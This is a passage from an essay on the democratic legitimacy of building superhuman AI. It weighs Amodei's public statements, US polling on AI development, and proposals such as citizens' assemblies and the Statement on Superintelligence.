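Companies don't ordinarily need a vote before they invent something. Adam Thierer defended that custom in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), arguing that people should be free to experiment with new technology unless someone can make a compelling case that it will seriously harm society. Samuel could accept this rule and argue that superhuman AI falls under its exception. They would then disagree about who has to prove what, and whether the proof must come before the technology exists.

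Amodei, who accepts that the risks are grave, has had to explain his own authority several times. On CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Rogelberg reports that when Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." He used the point to argue for regulation. According to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*, he has also said that governments had a part in almost every earlier major technology, and that he wouldn't have chosen to leave AI mainly to the private sector.

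The question came up again on 27 February 2026, in a dispute about military uses. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that fire without human involvement, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, Jo Ling Kent of CBS News asked Amodei why Americans should trust the head of a private company over their own government. Amodei answered that a private company can choose what to sell and that the government could use another contractor. He agreed that the arrangement was "not tenable" in the long term and said that Congress should settle the matter but doesn't move fast. Kent said that if AI kept advancing at the same pace, Congress would never catch up. Amodei replied that it would only have to catch up once, because the issues were few.

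The appeal to free enterprise supports a company's freedom to refuse a sale. A firm that won't sell a weapon leaves the customer free to look elsewhere. Samuel is asking about the freedom to build something that may endanger people who are neither buyers nor sellers, and the right to turn down a customer doesn't include that freedom.

A more serious objection is that political institutions are too slow. In his June essay, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree in The Lord of the Rings who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing advanced models alongside the essay. But a slow process doesn't by itself give anyone the right to go ahead. A new medicine stays off the US market while the drug regulator reviews it, even if the review takes a long time. Congress can also act quickly. In March 2020 it passed a $2.2 trillion relief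 law little more than two weeks after the World Health Organization called the coronavirus a pandemic, though a law written at that speed is a poor model for public deliberation.

The companies also help determine what Congress does. Rogelberg reports that in February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safety and regulation. That group opposes others backed by OpenAI's investors. Because industry money funds both sides, inaction by Congress is weak evidence that the public has agreed to anything.

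In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used." On CBS on 13 September, Kent asked whether he would give the technology to the government. Amodei said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He then said he didn't know about handing it over, but there could be oversight or joint governance by elected governments, and that would take years.

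The journalist Garrison Lovely, who quotes both statements, replied in November that for a technology this important, any legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build it, and that a say in how people use AI comes too late for that. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had developed the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having some say in their use. Lovely also points out that Amodei considers joint governance years away but has written that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as 2027. If he is right about both, governments would get their say after the most important decision had been made.

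Amodei's statements don't answer that point. But Lovely goes too far in concluding that Amodei would never accept being fully subordinate to any combination of governments, since joint governance might require it. Lovely's prediction that voters would refuse a technology designed to replace their labour is also uncertain, since they might accept if the offer included cures for diseases or a share of the wealth. Lovely's point about the order of decisions holds either way.

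### Would a good machine need permission?

If superhuman AI turned out to be safe, a consent requirement could delay its benefits. Amodei thinks that AI could help find cures for most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and even double the human lifespan, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Someone who will die without those cures could say that a majority has no more right to delay them than a company has to risk everyone's life. People usually treat withholding a benefit as less bad than imposing a danger, but a dying patient may not see much difference. This is a good reason to ask the public soon and to present the possible benefits along with the risks, but it doesn't entitle a company to weigh them for everyone.

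People also disagree about whom superhuman AI should benefit. On the podcast The Gray Area, Samuel has discussed "AI successionism", the view that AI is humanity's rightful successor. A successionist could call a future without human beings a success, and most of the people whose consent Samuel wants would presumably object.

In a later Vox essay, *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI's biggest problem*, Samuel asks whether even a well-behaved "AI god" would leave room for human choice. The essay opens with a story from the Talmud, which 112.ua's *AI Could Destroy Humanity* retells. Rabbi Eliezer was certain he was right about a point of religious law, and when the other sages disagreed, he performed miracles to prove that God was on his side. In the Talmud, a voice from heaven then confirms that he is right, but Rabbi Joshua answers that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority's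 ruling stands. Samuel argues that people are now having essentially the same debate about AI.

The comparison suits the demand for legitimacy because the sages deny that the heavenly voice can decide for them, even though it is supposed to be correct. Samuel notes that some researchers expect superintelligence to eventually make major decisions for humans, either by acting on its own or because people feel compelled to defer to its better judgement. Lazar and Pascal had worried about institutions handing over authority in this way. A minister who overruled a system with an excellent record would get the blame for every bad result, so few ministers would try. Making the system more trustworthy wouldn't solve this and might well make people defer sooner.

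One objection is that people already defer to doctors and engineers and are often better off for it. But people can also dismiss their doctors and engineers. If they could dismiss a superintelligence as easily, its good advice wouldn't threaten their freedom, and asking their permission beforehand would matter less. Otherwise, their last chance to refuse would be before anyone built it.

In the Talmud's story, the sages excommunicated Eliezer after outvoting him, much like the kind of majority that Masley fears. They were also a small group of scholars, and nobody had asked the public.

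## Polls, campaigns and proposals that ask for a public mandate

Pollsters have asked the public about AI, and campaigners have used the answers to demand that the public have a say. Few of those campaigners, if any, cite Samuel's 2024 essay. The clearest use of Samuel's work draws on the 2023 article, which Peter Biles quoted in Mind Matters to argue against "solutionism", the belief that technology can solve every problem. Biles then accused Meta of leaving Instagram's business model unchanged despite knowing that the app harmed adolescents, and suggested slowing down a little. Biles gave reasons to distrust technology companies but didn't address Samuel's question of who should decide.

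Other writers made the same demand independently. Lazar and Pascal called for a democratic greenlight eight months before Samuel's essay. In a lecture published the same month as the essay, Lazar said the most important question about powerful AI was whether the labs had democratic authorisation. Émile Torres's Truthdig article on the "tyrannical race" makes a similar argument and doesn't mention Samuel.

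### What Americans tell pollsters

Samuel's 2023 article draws on a poll finding that 63 percent of respondents supported regulation that would actively prevent superintelligence. The figure came from the AI Policy Institute, whose director Samuel quotes. It apparently comes from a survey of 1,118 voters that the polling firm YouGov ran online for the institute from 2 to 6 September 2023, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. The institute's press release, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, leads with other results and includes neither the 63 percent figure nor the question's wording. The wording matters because "actively prevent" could mean a permanent ban or a rule that lasts until someone shows the technology to be safe.

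The institute says it wants to "gauge and shape public opinion". It can still measure opinion honestly, but it chooses which questions to ask and which answers to announce.

Several 2023 polls collected by AI Impacts, a research group, show how much results can vary even on one policy. In one YouGov poll, 56 percent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and in another 80 percent did. About a quarter of people took neither side in the first poll, but almost nobody did in the second, which probably pushed undecided people to choose. Among those who took a side, the gap was much smaller, with about 74 percent support in the first poll and 81 percent in the second. The AI Policy Institute, though sympathetic to a pause, found only 49 percent support when it asked about a "legally enforced pause" on advanced research.

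The Future of Life Institute published a more detailed survey in October 2025. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran it, questioned 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 64 percent said either that it never should be (30 percent) or that it should wait until it could be made safe and controllable (34 percent). Another 16 percent were content with normal business processes or the fastest possible development. About half the sample would therefore accept superhuman AI on some terms, so the result is more a demand for conditions than a refusal.

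Respondents had first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks. It also included a forecast, attributed to many researchers, that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, which may have made people more cautious. When respondents then rated reasons for and against building superhuman AI, 67 percent called solving major scientific problems a good reason to build it, and 66 percent called the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to. Another 23 percent called extinction a bad reason not to build it. Some of them may have thought the danger wasn't real, but others probably misread the double negative.

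Ignorance doesn't explain the public's caution in the survey, which bears on the objection that people know too little to be asked. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI could already do. Among the best-informed group, 72 percent wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed until it was safe, compared with 49 percent of the worst-informed. However, people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually willing to support unrestricted development, as were people who worked in AI.

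Independent pollsters found similar unease in 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March telephone poll of 1,397 adults in which 74 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The same poll provides better evidence than Samuel had for the claim that use isn't consent. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. If growing use meant growing approval, the second figure should have fallen.

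Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from that year. Between 55 and 77 percent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The lowest and highest figures came from polls only about a week apart:

| | CBS News/YouGov | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and sample | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults |
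| Question | What companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | What companies should do about powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated" |
| Stop | 12% | 30% |
| Slow down | 43% | 47% |

Quinnipiac's question, unlike CBS's, gave respondents a reason for companies to stop and a point at which work could resume. The pollsters may also have reached different kinds of people, and opinion may have moved during the week. In the CBS poll, 68 percent of Democrats wanted companies to slow down or stop, compared with 41 percent of Republicans.

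### Why a poll isn't a mandate

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) says that its survey respondents' preference for independent oversight signals "a clear mandate" for caution. That conclusion is too strong. If 2,000 people could give a mandate by answering a questionnaire, a more enthusiastic sample next year could authorise OpenAI to build superintelligence, which the institute would hardly accept.

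Someone who answers a poll is describing an attitude, usually without expecting anything to follow, just as a patient who tells a friend that an operation sounds frightening hasn't refused it. The pollster chooses the question and the possible answers. The respondent may never have thought about the matter before, hears no evidence, and doesn't have to give up a possible cure or a job to say no. Nobody else has agreed to be bound by the answer either. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, says that polls offer only broad indicators of how people might judge different proposals.

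Polls can disprove a company's claim that it already has the public's general approval, though they can't serve as permission. None of these surveys found a majority that wanted development to continue at full speed. That supports Samuel's third premise, that the public hasn't agreed, but it doesn't show what people would decide after hearing the arguments.

When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents favoured international scientific organisations and government regulators, with technology companies in fourth place. This result is awkward for anyone who wants the public itself to decide. People may reasonably hand a decision to experts, and an elected legislature could do so on their behalf, but they would still need a way to make that choice and to reverse it.

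### Two advocates and their demands

Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley's ideologies, shares Samuel's complaint but wants a more drastic remedy. In Truthdig, Torres says that if AI companies took democracy seriously, they would immediately end all research meant to make AI more capable. Torres thinks a sane society would put the companies' chief executives on trial, and urges readers to boycott AI, protest and call their representatives. Samuel asks for none of this. Torres also objects to the AI already in use, so refusing AGI alone wouldn't meet Torres's demands.

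Torres also predicts that a public vote would probably end the whole endeavour. The article's evidence is mostly about how people feel about AI. A Glassdoor survey, for instance, found that the share of American employees with a favourable view of AI had fallen from 81 percent in 2019 to 43 percent, but employees who dislike AI at work would not necessarily vote to abolish it. Only 12 percent chose "stop" in the CBS poll, and the 30 percent who chose it in Quinnipiac's wanted a halt until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. These polls also do not establish Lovely's narrower prediction that voters would refuse AGI, but Samuel's argument does not depend on either prediction.

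In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Mackenzie Austin (2026) focuses more on how officials and executives make decisions about AI. In late September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a "morally binding" agreement at the White House to regulate themselves. The next morning, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission revealed that his agency had been investigating several of them. Austin sees no legislative choice, open process or public vote in these events, only the administration choosing what to permit or punish.

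The companies' plan doesn't reassure Austin. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a body to coordinate safety testing and incident reports, modelled on the organisation American stockbrokers use to regulate themselves. Austin points out that the brokers' arrangement works because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, whereas the AI body would have no such supervisor.

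Austin wants whatever replaces these arrangements to be representative, transparent and accountable. This demand is weaker than Samuel's, because a regulator could meet it while letting companies build AGI without public consent. The polls Austin cites fit the weaker demand. In one, 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down, but people can support such standards and still want AI to be developed.

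### Four ways of asking

Some people have tried to obtain a public mandate or proposed a way to do so. Anthropic consulted members of the public in 2023, and campaigners included a condition about public support in the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025. In 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a global citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence and deliberate. American voters also decided local ballot measures on data centres that year.

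| | Who decides | On what question | With what force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's consultation | About 1,000 Americans suggest and vote; Anthropic decides what to use | Which principles a chatbot should follow | None beyond the company's own choice |
| Statement on Superintelligence | The public and scientists, by unstated means | Whether to lift a proposed ban | None in law; signatures on an appeal |
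| Landemore's assembly | A group reflecting humanity's diversity | How fast frontier AI should advance | Assurance among rivals, without coercion |
| Data centre measures | Local voters | Whether or how companies may build locally | Local law, where a measure is binding |

In Anthropic's exercise, run with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's suggestions. Researchers turned the popular ones into a "constitution", the list of principles a model learns to follow, and trained a small model on it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang and colleagues, reports that the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's list and did about as well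 on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

So ordinary people can contribute usefully to a technical project, which is another reply to the objection about public ignorance. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) agrees that the experiment showed democratic input to be workable, but denies that a company can gain democratic authority by being open or taking its principles seriously. Abiri wants public institutions to hold that authority, and suggests letting democratic publics take part directly in drafting the constitutions. Even this would leave Samuel's question unanswered if the drafting began only after someone had decided to build a powerful AI.

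The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute released it on 22 October 2025, three days after publishing its survey. Early signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon.

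Both conditions must hold, so even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, the ban would stand until the public supported building one. This makes the statement the closest of the four to Samuel's demand for legitimacy, though it covers only superintelligence and Samuel's essay also covers AGI. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify whose support counts as "buy-in", how much is enough or how to measure it. A poll might be sufficient, and so might support won through a good advertising campaign. By the Future of Life Institute's own figures, however, nobody could have claimed strong buy-in in 2025, when only 16 percent of Americans accepted the development of superhuman AI under existing conditions.

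In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, try to solve the problem of rivals who won't slow down. They compare the race to a "stag hunt", where everyone does best by cooperating but cooperating alone is the worst outcome. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A country then expects to gain from slowing down if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. A shared slowdown therefore requires confidence between rivals, but not a world government to enforce it.

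Landemore and Tang want that confidence to come from verification and a witness whom all sides can believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which helps with verification. But the labs engage those evaluators and set their risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust them. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly independent of the labs and national governments.

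The proposal depends on the numbers in the example. If leading alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a country would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and no witness could change that. Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage implies something like the higher figure. President Trump seems to agree. Hendrix notes that he told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang reply, in effect, that a lead is worth less than it looks if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. An assembly could help persuade governments of this, but governments would have to believe it before the assembly's assurances did any good.

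Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had earlier suggested replacing OpenAI's appointed board members with a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world, or adding one to the board, according to Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy. Their plan resembles the board Altman described in 2016, but with a lottery instead of elections. It would have given citizens a place inside the company, whereas the new proposal relies on the trust of governments.

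Citizens' assemblies seem suited to the kind of question Samuel wants to ask. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends them for judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, because such questions need careful discussion and don't usually require members to diagnose an urgent technical fault. Its example is France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, in which 150 people chosen by lot turned an emissions target into detailed policies. President Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened many others. A global climate assembly had even less leverage in 2021, when its 100 members presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that no government had to act on.

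The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation central to international AI governance. It also wants community decisions about AI to be "informed by everyone who they affect". This falls short of Samuel's maxim, which has everyone decide, because a government can know what people want and still ignore it.

Voters had more direct power over data centres in November 2026, when local ballot measures in the United States let them decide whether or how companies could build nearby. These were decisions about land use, so a vote against a data centre was not necessarily a vote against AGI. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those opponents, 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. The poll didn't offer the dangers of superhuman AI as a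 possible reason, so it can't show how many people had them in mind. Someone could vote against a local data centre and still want AGI built in the next state, or fear AGI but welcome the jobs and tax revenue from a data centre. A company that loses such a vote can also look for another site, and the AI it builds there will still affect the people who voted no.
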